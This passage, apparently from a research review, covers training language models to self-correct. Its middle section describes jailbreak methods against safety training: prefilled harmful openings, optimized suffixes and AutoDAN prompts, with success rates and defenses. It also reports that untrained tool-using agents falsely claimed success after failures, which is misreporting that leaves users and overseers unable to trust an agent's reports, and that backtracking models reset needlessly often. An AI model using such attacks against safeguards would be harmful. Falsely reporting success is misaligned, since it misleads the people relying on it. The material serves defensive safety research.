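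Two control runs showed that longer answers were not the cause. Llama stayed at about 30–35% when the examples contained empty reasoning, or placeholder text as long as Claude's reasoning. In another test, every example showed the right habits but ended in a wrong solution, and Llama did as well as it did with correct examples.

The wrong solutions are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model learns by copying successful repairs, because they contained no finished repair to copy. For the same reason, they are not correction traces in the strict sense. More likely, the model picked up the habit of changing course from them and then learned from rewards when this was useful. Claude's examples showed plenty of backtracking, which may be why they did not lead to collapse, whereas Kumar and colleagues' traces did.

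The habit can also come from examples of other tasks. Gandhi and colleagues also collected mathematical web pages rich in these behaviors, had a model rewrite them as questions with worked reasoning, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, Llama again did about as well as Qwen. It improved much less when the pages used for pretraining showed little of these behaviors.

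These experiments support traces as a first step before on-policy practice, not as a replacement for it, because they mainly measured accuracy after reinforcement learning, during which the model worked on its own mistakes. Supervised training plays a similar role in S²R, MM-ReCoder and the first phase of RISE.

*Self-Correction Bench* gives another reason to think that models often lack the habit of correcting themselves more than the ability. The benchmark places identical errors in outside text and in the model's own output. On its GSM8K-based test, errors in outside text prompted 179.5% more correction words, such as "wait", than errors in the model's own output. According to Petrova and Vejsiu, adding "Wait" to the output reduced models' blind spot for their own errors by 89.3%. Yet the same word led to almost no corrections in Ding and colleagues' vision-language model. Because the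 benchmark's errors are inserted, a model may also find them easier to fix than those left after its own best effort.

### Replies that begin harmfully and turn to refusal

In safety training, the mistake to recover from is usually the start of a harmful reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, showed that safety training mostly changes the first few words a model writes. For a harmful reply h to a request x, the probability is

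π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) · π(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Safety training can make the whole reply improbable by lowering only the probability of its first words. If an attacker supplies those words, the probability of the rest may be almost as high as it was before training.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples, each containing a harmful request, a harmful reply and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse immediately; otherwise, they gave it the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful reply and trained it to refuse from there. The loss covered only the refusal. They also trained on the model's original answers to harmless requests, to keep it from becoming less useful.

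| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adding an optimized string to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varying the sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

In the first two rows, the harmful text came from a jailbroken GPT-3.5, so the tested model recovered from another model's words. In the last two, the tested model wrote the whole reply itself. Those tests are closer to recovery from its own mistakes, but the attack success rate doesn't distinguish replies in which the model stopped partway from those in which it refused at the start.

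### Training a model to discard an unsafe reply

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to write a reset marker when a reply became unsafe and then start again. The user sees only the text after the marker.

The first training stage was SFT on unsafe openings followed by the marker and a safe reply. The second used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred output relative to a rejected one. In some pairs, the preferred output was a reset rather than the rest of an unsafe reply, and in others it was the rest of a safe reply rather than a reset followed by an unsafe one. The replies in both stages came from existing datasets, not from the model being trained.

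| Training | Gemma-2-2B: unsafe replies | Gemma-2-2B: resets | Llama-3-8B: unsafe replies | Llama-3-8B: resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 10.6% | – | 5.3% | – |
| SFT with resets | 9.0% | 2.4% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary SFT and DPO | 10.8% | – | 5.2% | – |
| SFT and DPO with resets | 6.1% | 60.6% | 1.5% | 49.9% |

The models wrote these replies themselves, so this tests them on their own mistakes. With imitation alone, they almost never reset. With preference training they reset often, even though the data were still off-policy. For this skill, comparing good and bad outcomes mattered more than sampling from the current model.

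They also reset far more often than necessary. Llama reset in about half its replies to these risky prompts, even though only about 5% of its replies were unsafe with ordinary training. The resets added a second to the average wait for a visible answer and cut throughput by about 12%. On ordinary tasks, the models almost never reset.

The models recognized harmful text more readily when an attacker had inserted it than when they had written it themselves. Gemma reset 92.7% of the time when an attacker supplied a harmful opening. Against AutoDAN, which uses elaborate prompts to make the model write the harmful text itself, Gemma reset only 23.5% of the time, and the attack succeeded in 60% of cases. The unusual prompts may explain part of the difference. Llama's reset rate fell less, from 98.9% to 84.5%.

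A full restart also throws away any useful text. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) proposes replacing only the unsafe passage. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) shortens the correction by having the model state how far to go back, and adds reinforcement learning. To make its examples, one model wrote questions and answers, and another marked the safety violations.

### Whether the safety effect lasts

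Qi and colleagues trained on harmful openings of at most 100 tokens. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested models trained this way on much longer openings, written by a model they had deliberately made harmful. At 500 tokens, the trained models refused only about 40% of the time. One, Gemma-2-9B, refused 47% to 61% of the time depending on the test set, while the version without this training almost never refused. The training therefore still helped well beyond the lengths it covered, but much less reliably. The test counted only refusals that used set phrases within the next 50 tokens, so it may have missed some recoveries.

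The models could still recognize the harm at that depth. When the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens a model's turn, most well-aligned models refused more than 95% of the time. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity at that marker detected nearly all the harmful replies, even after 2,500 tokens. As in the reasoning tests, the models seem to have the knowledge they need but lack a trigger to use it.

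*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that training on longer harmful openings only protects a longer stretch of the reply. The underlying problem is that a model tends to continue whatever it has begun, including harmful text that starts in the middle of a reply. The paper therefore proposes training against harmful insertions at any point.

Later fine-tuning can also weaken recovery. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data reduced their model's safety less than the original's, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the protection. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) describes a way to restore safety that fine-tuning for a task has damaged. After this repair, attacks that supplied a harmful opening still succeeded 44.5% of the time.

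### Why tool failures may be easier to learn from

An agent that uses external tools encounters failures that are not in its own text, such as a timeout or a rejected password. For *PALADIN* (2025), Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues inserted such failures into records of tool use. GPT-5 then wrote the recoveries, producing more than 50,000 traces. Fine-tuning gave extra weight to the steps that corrected the failure.

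At run time, PALADIN also looks up the most similar failure in a table of more than 55 cases and applies the listed fix. The columns below show the share of failures each version recovered from, to separate the effects of training and lookup. The critic version did not have PALADIN's training. Instead, a separate model detected errors and the agent chose from a set of prepared fixes.

| Model | Untrained | SFT on successful runs | PALADIN, no lookup | Critic with prepared fixes | Full PALADIN |
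|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 49.2% | 48.6% | 63.4% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 32.8% | 61.4% | 76.3% | 89.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.7% | 33.5% | 73.3% | 81.7% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 51.4% | 81.2% | 89.9% | 96.1% |

Training on recovery traces helped three of the four models far more than training on successful runs did, but for Llama it was no more helpful. Access to prepared fixes helped more than the training in every case, although the two worked best together.

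PALADIN also made false reports of success less common. Untrained Llama claimed success after 82.4% of failures, compared with 19.3% for full PALADIN and 42.6% for PALADIN without the lookup. In these tests, GPT-5 simulated the tools and graded the agents. It had also written the training recoveries, so its grading may have favored agents that behaved as it would.

The failures in these tests were inserted, but that matters less here than in reasoning. An overloaded server returns the same message whichever model called it, and any model should respond by waiting, trying again, and giving up after several attempts. If the server rejects the agent's credentials, the agent should stop and report the problem. The agent can see from the message that something went wrong and often what to do, so the correction is externally informed. Training the model doesn't change the message, so distribution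 shift is a smaller threat. This may be why LoRA was enough for PALADIN even though it had failed in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

The argument is weaker for failures that the agent causes, such as a call with invalid arguments. As an agent learns to format its calls, its remaining errors change, so data collected in advance may no longer match them. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) raises this objection, and its method simulates errors during training instead. *Recoverability Has a Law* (2026) still trains its recovery policy on simulated failures, but treats that policy as a stable reference for analysis, not as the best possible one.

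### Errors without an error message

Many of an agent's worst mistakes produce no error message. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 619 failed runs by six agents that operate desktop software. Most root causes were planning or perception errors, such as using records from the wrong year. In 78.1% of cases, the error became visible only three or more steps later, with a median delay of 17 steps. In two earlier datasets, by contrast, most errors were failed actions such as invalid clicks.

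To train a model to recover from these harder errors, Hu and colleagues collected real failures from several agents. The learner, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, continued from each faulty state with hints about the mistake, and if the learner never succeeded, a stronger model took over. They then removed the hints and trained on more than 8,500 successful recoveries. This nearly reverses the roles in RISE's main version, since other agents supplied many of the mistakes and the learner wrote most of the fixes itself with the help of hints.

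On new tasks, the model took over from a failed run without being warned of the error. After training, it noticed the error in 35.2% of cases, up from 19.9%, and its average task-completion score rose from 5.0% to 16.1%. It also solved more tasks from a clean start (24.5%, up from 9.2%, on one benchmark), so part of the improvement probably came from greater general skill with the software.

*ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents should learn from their own failures because invented failures may not match the real ones. Its 9-billion-parameter agent solved 34.8% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, while TermiGen, a 32-billion-parameter agent trained by SFT on inserted errors, solved 19.3%. But ReTerm's starting model already solved 20.2% before any recovery training, and ReTerm added reinforcement learning, so the comparison is weak evidence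 about whose mistakes make better traces.

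## Do trained models repair errors or just make fewer of them?

The three views differ on how to teach self-correction, but the scores used to support them don't always measure repair. Accuracy after revision also rises when a model solves more problems on the first attempt or stops changing right answers to wrong ones.

### Where SCoRe's improvement came from

On MATH, Kumar and colleagues used SCoRe to raise Gemini's correction gain by 15.6 points, mostly because the model introduced fewer errors when revising. It changed correct answers to wrong ones on 1.4% of the problems instead of 15.8%, which accounts for 14.4 points. It repaired wrong answers on 5.8% instead of 4.6%, which accounts for the other 1.2 points, or six problems in a test of 500. On HumanEval, most of the improvement came from repairs. The model repaired 15.2% of the problems instead of 7.9%, which accounts for 7.3 points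 of the 9.2-point gain.

These figures are shares of all problems. SCoRe also left fewer wrong first answers to repair on MATH, so shares of the wrong and right first answers give a fairer comparison:

| | Base model | Pair-SFT | SCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, wrong answers repaired | 23 of 237 (9.7%) | 27 of 238 (11.3%) | 29 of 200 (14.5%) |
| MATH, right answers damaged | 79 of 263 (30.0%) | 18 of 262 (6.9%) | 7 of 300 (2.3%) |
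| HumanEval, wrong answers repaired | 13 of 76 (17.1%) | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 25 of 78 (32.1%) |
| HumanEval, right answers damaged | 8 of 88 (9.1%) | 10 of 92 (10.9%) | 5 of 86 (5.8%) |

At the base model's repair rate, SCoRe would have repaired 19 of its 200 mistakes on MATH, so the training added about ten repairs, not six. Changing one quantity at a time in the formula for the correction gain separates the effects of training. The lower damage rate alone raises the gain from −11.2 to +3.4 points. The higher repair rate then raises it to +5.6, and the better first answers lower it to +4.4, because they leave fewer mistakes to repair and more correct answers to damage. The higher repair rate therefore adds 2.3 points, not 1.2, which is still a small part of the 15.6-point total increase.

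Even that small part is uncertain. The rise from 9.7% to 14.5% is only about 1.5 standard errors, and SCoRe repaired just two more MATH problems than Pair-SFT. Most of the evidence that reinforcement learning teaches repair comes from HumanEval's 164 programming problems, where SCoRe repaired 25 programs to Pair-SFT's seven and its result was about 2.2 standard errors above the base model's.

In SCoRe's favor, the mistakes that remain after a model improves are probably harder to fix. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Li in which weaker models corrected their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones, whose errors were deeper. If SCoRe's training removed the easy mistakes from the first attempts, even a constant repair rate would suggest that the model had become better at correcting itself.

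The model also seems to have spoiled fewer correct answers for reasons beyond a reluctance to change answers, which would have reduced repairs too. Before training, 102 MATH answers changed between right and wrong, and only 23 of those changes were repairs. After SCoRe, 29 of 36 changes were repairs, compared with 27 of 45 after Pair-SFT. SCoRe made the model better at choosing which answers to change, even if it added few repairs.

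That judgment may not hold up when someone argues with the model. Abbasloo and Cheng had other models challenge each answer. Qwen3-8B ended on the right answer 84.1% of the time when it was initially wrong and the challenger was right, but only 53.3% of the time when it was initially right and the challenger was wrong. The figures for Gemma-2 9B were 93.2% and 25.1%. A model can therefore get a high repair rate on this test by giving in to almost every challenge. SCoRe training barely changed how often these two models gave up right answers.

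A general repair skill should also keep working on later attempts. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) treats the repair rate r and the damage rate d as constant from round to round, so accuracy approaches r/(r + d). At its measured rates on MATH, SCoRe would reach 68% on the third attempt and eventually 86%. Its actual accuracy rose only slightly above 64.4% before leveling off. The first revision probably fixed most of the mistakes the model could fix.

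### What reflection adds in reasoning models

Reasoning models revise their work within a single response, without being told to. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this changes the answer. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked each line where a response reached a candidate answer, and human checkers accepted 94% of the 426 marks they examined. Kang and colleagues counted each stretch of text between consecutive candidate answers as a reflection.

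Over 90% of the reflections confirmed the earlier answer, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but added only 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy.

The 90% figure includes reflections that follow a right answer and so have nothing to repair, which means it doesn't measure how often models repair errors. The models also reflected more on easy problems, where the first answer was usually right, than on hard ones. Reflection still improved accuracy. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and its accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of hard competition problems, fell from 70.8% to 65.0%.

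Kang and colleagues then tested what supervised training on reflections teaches. They took long solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B, cut them off after one to six candidate answers, and had the original model write the ending. The six datasets had the same number of tokens, so those with longer solutions covered fewer problems. Two smaller models scored 4.05 points higher on average when trained on solutions with six candidate answers than on solutions with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and reflection for 0.3, even though the models wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per response.

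All the shortened solutions still ended in the right answer, so the extra reflections can have shown few repairs, if any. A second experiment dealt with this directly. Kang and colleagues found about 6,000 problems for which Qwen3-8B had written one solution containing a repair and another that only confirmed a right answer. They varied the share of problems represented by the solution with a repair. The chance of repair below is the probability that a wrong candidate answer is followed by a right one:

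| Solutions containing a repair | Llama-3.1-8B: chance of repair | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B: chance of repair | Qwen2.5-7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 26.9% | 4.1% | 44.1% |
| 25% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 4.6% | 44.8% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 27.3% | 4.5% | 43.1% |
| 75% | 5.0% | 25.6% | 4.3% | 44.4% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 26.6% | 3.6% | 44.1% |

Showing the models more repairs did not change their chance of repairing an error. This counts against the view that well-made traces from another model teach correction, because these traces were real repairs by a capable model. However, all five datasets could have raised the chance of repair by the same amount, because even the solutions without repairs were full of rechecking. Only a comparison with the models before training would rule that out.

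### Why the reinforcement learning result does not refute SCoRe

Kang and colleagues also compared two reasoning models before and after reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.7 points from better first answers and 0.1 from reflection. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the corresponding gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points.

Those runs rewarded a response that was right from the start as much as one that made a mistake and then fixed it, and they did nothing to keep the model's first answers from changing while it learned to revise. Gemini showed much the same pattern after training on single attempts, and Kumar and colleagues designed SCoRe because ordinary rewards had not produced correction. The results of Kang and colleagues support the view that ordinary rewards don't teach correction, but they don't test whether SCoRe does.

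Ordinary rewards can also improve repair without improving first answers. In *Confident First, Reflective Second*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about videos and then look at the video again. Rewarding the outcome raised the gain from looking again from −0.3 to +0.5 points on one test, while accuracy on first answers stayed at about 60%. But this model could retrieve frames it had not yet seen, so its second look provided new information, which a mathematics model does not get from rereading its own solution.

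Better first answers may themselves include repairs. If a model notices a slip halfway through a solution and fixes it before reaching an answer, Kang and colleagues' method counts that as a correct first try. *FoE* (2026) examined how reasoning models handle errors inside their solutions. In the first solution, 67.1% of the cases were true corrections and 32.4% were what the paper calls fake ones. In later solutions, fake corrections and refusals to correct became the most common behaviors. Much of the successful repair may therefore happen before the first answer, which is where the usual measurements begin.

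Reinforcement learning could be improving this early repair. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) replaced a few of a base model's word choices with those of a version trained with reinforcement learning, which made the base model more accurate. Inserting "Wait" by fixed rules did not have the same benefit, even though it made words like this far more common than in the base model's own text. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning may make a model better at detecting when its reasoning has gone wrong. This is still a conjecture, because many of the replaced words had nothing to do with reflection.

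### Errors that models fix only when they seem to be someone else's

A model may fail to repair a mistake because it doesn't know better, or because nothing prompts it to use what it knows. Ken Tsui designed *Self-Correction Bench* to separate the two. For identical errors, the blind spot is

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message)

Llama-3.1-8B corrected grade-school mathematics solutions with inserted errors, reaching the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error came from the user and 1.9% when it was in the model's own reply. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy between the two cases, was 97% (1 − 0.019/0.652). Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%, and 14 open models without reasoning training averaged 64.5%.

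In these cases, the model had the knowledge it needed to correct its errors. Tsui found a pattern in Llama's internal activity that distinguishes errors in the user's message from errors in the model's own output. Shifting the activity toward the "user" side while the model processed its own error raised accuracy on the same problems from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%. A random shift of the same size raised it to 2.8%.

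Supervised training can teach a model much of the missing ability to correct its own errors. After fine-tuning on 5,306 reasoning traces from another source, Llama's accuracy on errors in its own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. The drop in its blind spot slightly overstates this improvement, because accuracy on the user's errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which also shrinks the ratio. Two Llama models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 600,000 reasoning traces had blind spots 84.1% smaller than the originals. In reasoning models generally, the blind spot was small or negative.

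This seems to contradict the flat repair rates in *First Try Matters*, but the two experiments compared different things. Tsui compared models before and after they learned to recheck. Kang and colleagues compared datasets that all contained rechecking but differed in how often it led to a repair. Perhaps a model needs training examples of rechecking but gains little when more of them end in a repair. That would fit the Countdown experiments, in which examples that showed good habits but reached wrong solutions worked as well as correct ones.

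The inserted errors also make repair look easier than it is. Tsui took mistakes that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as someone else's. The models fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share they knew enough to fix. If the true share is close to that bound, better triggers alone will not get small models to repair most of their own mistakes.

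Noticing an error and fixing it can also be separate abilities. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) placed a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's recorded thoughts and asked the model to check its work. In other versions, they repeated the claim word for word, labeled as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. Llama-3.3-70B never pointed out the error when the claim appeared only in the model's own thoughts, but did so 86.7% of the time when the claim also appeared in memory. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 53.3% to 93.3% with the most effective label. In a test of Qwen2.5-72B, part of the effect came from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text.

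Of the two reasoning models tested, gpt-oss-20B already pointed out the error 76.7% of the time, and the labels made no significant difference. Qwen3-30B improved only with the memory label, from 53.3% to 83.3%. Each figure comes from just 30 problems. The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error, so relabeling made them report more errors but did not improve their final answers.

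### When a right second answer is not a repair

A model can also go from wrong to right because it got another try. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave small programming models up to eight retries after a failed program. In one condition they saw the failed program and the test results. In another they got only the original task again:

| Qwen2.5-Coder | Fresh attempts | Failed program and test results |
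|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 74.9% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 77.8% | 73.5% |
| 7 billion parameters | 82.0% | 81.0% |

Feedback seemed to add 12.2 points to the smallest model's score when compared with no retries, but the score was 6.1 points lower than with fresh attempts. Models produced a nearly identical program in 33% to 68% of retries when they saw the failed one, and in 2% to 14% when they didn't. Verma's models had no correction training, so these results are not evidence against SCoRe. In Kumar and colleagues' own comparison at equal compute, revising solutions beat generating more of them.

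Luck can explain even more of the improvement on open-ended tasks. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to write new trick questions for a psychological test. After the models reflected on their failed questions and tried again, the share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%. The share could not fall, because the models retried only the failures. In 80.8% of the classified cases, the new attempt repeated the earlier type of failure. Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that the improvement came largely from chance.

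Some apparent repairs involve no change of answer. In *The Calibration Floor*, Hy3, a large recent model, gained 8.0 points between attempts on GSM8K and 27.5 points on a general knowledge test. On both tests, the gain was zero among questions where the scoring program could read both answers.

### What measurement would decide the matter

Researchers need to measure repairs as a share of wrong first answers and damage as a share of right ones. *REIN* (2026), on training models to reflect and to abstain, reports that reflection repaired 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9%). *SIRIS* (2026) tested whether current models can tell when an error in a simulation invalidates a research recommendation. When GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed its choices, it corrected 31 errors and introduced 10, which raised its score by 12 points. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15,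 for a gain of one point. Such counts show how well a finished model revises, but showing how training changed this ability also requires counts from the same model before training.

The models must also revise the same first answers, or better first attempts will distort the comparison. Kumar and colleagues came close to this with MBPP-R, where Pair-SFT and SCoRe repaired nearly the same share of PaLM 2's faulty programs. The two kinds of training were therefore about equally good at fixing the same mistakes, but the test could not measure how often models made correct answers wrong or repaired their own mistakes.

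A decisive experiment would train copies of one base model in three ways: multi-turn reinforcement learning, supervised training on the model's own mistakes, and supervised training on traces from other models. The three copies and the base model would then revise the same pool of right and wrong answers, written by all four. They would also solve the same problems without seeing the earlier answers. If a trained copy fixes more errors than the base model but does just as well without the earlier answer, it has become better at mathematics. If it does better when it sees the earlier answer, and changes no more right answers to wrong ones than the base model does, it has learned to repair errors.

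The test would also have to be larger than those used so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the repair rate from 9.7% to 14.5%, researchers would need about 720 wrong answers per model, or somewhat fewer if all the models revise the same ones. Kumar and colleagues had between 200 and 238 wrong answers per model on the MATH test.

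## Whose mistakes, or which training objective?

SCoRe and RISE are hard to compare because each changed several things at once. In SCoRe, the learner wrote fixes for its own current answers and was trained with rewards. In the main version of RISE, the learner also supplied the mistakes, but a stronger model wrote the fixes for it to imitate. Either method's success could come from the source of the mistakes, the source of the fixes, or the training objective (imitation or reward).

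### How imitation and reward differ

The two objectives are closer than their names suggest. Both train the model to increase the average of

w(y) · log π(y | x)

where y is an output and w(y) is its weight. In SFT, every recorded output has a weight of 1. STaR discards wrong outputs, which amounts to a weight of 0. The simplest form of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, has the same weights as STaR, but y comes from the current model at every step. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, describe this form as SFT on the model's own correct answers.

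Many reinforcement learning methods also subtract the average reward. If two of eight attempts at a problem are right, the right ones get a weight of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The negative weight makes failures less likely, which imitation cannot do directly. Switching from imitation to reward can therefore bring fresher data, a penalty for failures, or both.

### What each experiment changed

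Results in the table can be compared only within a group. The SCoRe group shows the gain between two attempts on MATH, and the RISE group shows Mistral-7B's gain over five turns on GSM8K. The software group shows the share of issues that the 32-billion-parameter student resolved, and the DRIFT group shows the share of problems that Qwen2.5-3B solved within five attempts.

| Experiment | Source of mistakes | Source of fixes | Objective | Result |
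|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SCoRe group** | | | | |
| STaR | Learner, each round | Learner | Imitation | −14.2 |
| Pair-SFT | Learner, stored | Learner, written separately | Imitation | +1.8 |
| Plain multi-turn reinforcement learning | Learner, current | Learner | Reward | No rise in gain |
| SCoRe | Learner, current | Learner | Reward with safeguards | +4.4 |
| SCoRe, stored first answers | Learner, stored | Learner | Reward with safeguards | +0.2 |
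| SCoRe, STaR in Stage II | Learner, each round | Learner | Reward, then imitation | +2.2 |
| **RISE group** | | | | |
| RISE | Learner, each round | Stronger model | Weighted imitation | +23.9 |
| RISE, swapped mistakes | Llama2-7B | Stronger model | Weighted imitation | +24.5 |
| **Software group** | | | | |
| Expert runs | Expert | Expert | Imitation | 34.4% |
| Expert runs and corrections | Student and expert | Expert | Imitation | 39.0% |
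| Student's successful runs | Student, stored | Student | Imitation | Below the initial 31.2% |
| **DRIFT group** | | | | |
| Five-turn SFT | Learner, stored | Learner | Imitation, equal weights | 54.9% |
| DRIFT | Learner, stored | Learner | Imitation, weighted by return | 60.5% |
| UFO | Learner, current | Learner | Reward | 60.2% |

Training SCoRe on stored first answers changed only the mistakes it learned from, and this almost eliminated the gain. The two RISE runs also differed only in the mistakes, yet Mistral did as well with Llama2's mistakes as with its own. The results may conflict because a stronger model wrote the fixes in the RISE runs, while the learner wrote its own in SCoRe. A stronger model's answer teaches the learner something about the problem no matter who made the mistake, but a learner that writes its own fixes has to find the error in the answer it reads.

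The software experiments suggest that the fixes matter at least as much as the mistakes. Training on runs that the student began and the expert finished helped, but training on the student's own successful runs did harm, so starting from the student's own behavior was not enough. Lauffer and colleagues note that such data become off-policy as training proceeds and suggest collecting them in several rounds. Fresher runs might therefore have done less harm. The fixes mattered in RISE too. Kumar and colleagues describe its results without a teacher as minor improvements, in line with what they found for STaR.

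In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, which is not in the table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the mistakes and the corrections used to train Llama. Each example contained an off-topic opening, an admission of the error and a proper answer. After training, Llama tried to correct itself more often, but not more successfully. But the researchers kept steering its activations during the correction, which may have limited how good any correction could be.

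The effect of the objective is harder to isolate in SCoRe. Replacing reinforcement learning with STaR in Stage II mainly changed the objective, and accuracy fell, but STaR also samples in rounds and discards most of its samples. Kumar and colleagues tried to give all methods the same number of samples and updates. Before training, however, Gemini went from a wrong first answer to a right second one on only about one in 22 test problems. At that rate, keeping only successful corrections leaves far less to learn from than reinforcement learning gets from the same samples.

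### DRIFT as a test of the objective

The five-turn SFT run in Mu and colleagues' comparison is DRIFT with every weight set to 1, so the weights are the only difference. They follow from the reinforcement learning objective in five steps:

1. Let p(τ) be the probability that the trained model produces a whole sequence of attempts τ, and p_ref(τ) the probability under the starting model. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximizes J = average of R(τ) − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref), where R is the return.
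2. If p could be any distribution, the best one would be p\*(τ) = p_ref(τ) · exp(R(τ)/β) / Z. This is the starting model's behavior, tilted toward sequences with high returns.
3. Substituting p\* into the objective gives J = β log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p\*). Training can't change the first term, so maximizing J means moving p toward p\*.
4. KL(p ‖ p\*) is an average over the current model's outputs, so each update needs new samples. DRIFT minimizes KL(p\* ‖ p) instead. Both are zero when p equals p\*, and they are nearly equal when the two distributions are close.
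5. That average is over outputs from p\*, which nobody can sample directly. Stored samples from p_ref can stand in for them if each gets the weight p\*/p_ref, which is exp(R/β) / Z. The result is weighted SFT.

In the derivation, the model trains on every answer in a sequence. But the earlier answers in a successful sequence are wrong, and they would get the same large weight as the right one. Mu and colleagues tried this on MATH problems and got lower accuracy than when they trained on the last answer alone.

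A sequence that ends in a right answer on turn L earns 0.9^(L−1), and one that never succeeds earns 0. Repeating an answer lowers the return in both cases. Suppose four of a problem's 16 stored sequences succeed on the first turn, four succeed on the second, and eight fail without repeating an answer. With β = 0.1, their weights are about 2.9, 1.1 and 0.0001. DRIFT therefore gives the failures almost no weight and favors a right first answer over a correction. But if all 16 fail without repeating an answer, every weight is 1, and the model imitates wrong answers. With fewer samples per problem, groups with equal returns became more common, and performance moved toward that of unweighted SFT.

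The weights added 5.6 points for both Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. On Qwen2.5-7B too, UFO, which trains on fresh attempts, scored within half a point of DRIFT. In this comparison, then, nearly all the advantage of reinforcement learning over unweighted SFT came from how training weighted the outputs rather than from using fresh ones.

That result has two limits. First, unweighted SFT trains equally on failed and successful answers, so removing the failures might have produced much of the benefit. Mu and colleagues did not test five-turn SFT on successes alone. Their version of STaR filters out failures and scored 5.4 and 3.1 points below DRIFT on the two smaller models, but it had only two turns. Second, the model was always told when its answer was wrong, so it never had to decide whether to change a right answer. That decision may be the part of self-correction that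 depends most on seeing the model's current mistakes.

The training objective also made less difference when models didn't practice correction. After single-turn training, Qwen2.5-3B scored 51.7% with SFT and 51.2% with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Llama scored 49.9% with SFT and 51.6% with PPO.

DRIFT's main advantage is that it takes less time than UFO. It samples 16 sequences per problem once, whereas UFO must generate new ones throughout its 200 updates. Mu and colleagues measured total time, including sampling, on two sets of four GPUs. As they allowed more turns, DRIFT's time stayed close to that of SFT, while UFO's rose steeply.

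Fresh samples still helped a little. On Qwen2.5-3B, replacing the stored sequences with fresh ones halfway through training raised DRIFT's score from 60.5% to 61.2%. Using DRIFT for the first half and UFO for the second gave 62.5%, but using SFT for the first half was no better than using UFO throughout. All these runs had the same number of updates. Stored data may be good enough to start teaching a model to correct itself, and on-policy training may then improve it further.

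### Does reward generalize better?

Outside self-correction, the best-known comparison comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game and a navigation task, then changed the rules. In the card game, the model had to make 24 from four cards. Face cards counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In navigation, directions such as "north" became "left" and "right". Both methods started from the same model, which had already had some SFT, and used equal compute:

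| Accuracy under the new rules | Before | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation steps, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation steps, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

During reinforcement learning, the model saw its earlier attempts and a checker's messages, and could try again. In the text card game, training with one attempt raised accuracy under the new rules by only 0.48 points, while training with ten raised it by 5.99 points for the same compute. Reward alone therefore helped little, and practice at revising seems to have helped more, although extra chances to answer may account for part of the gain.

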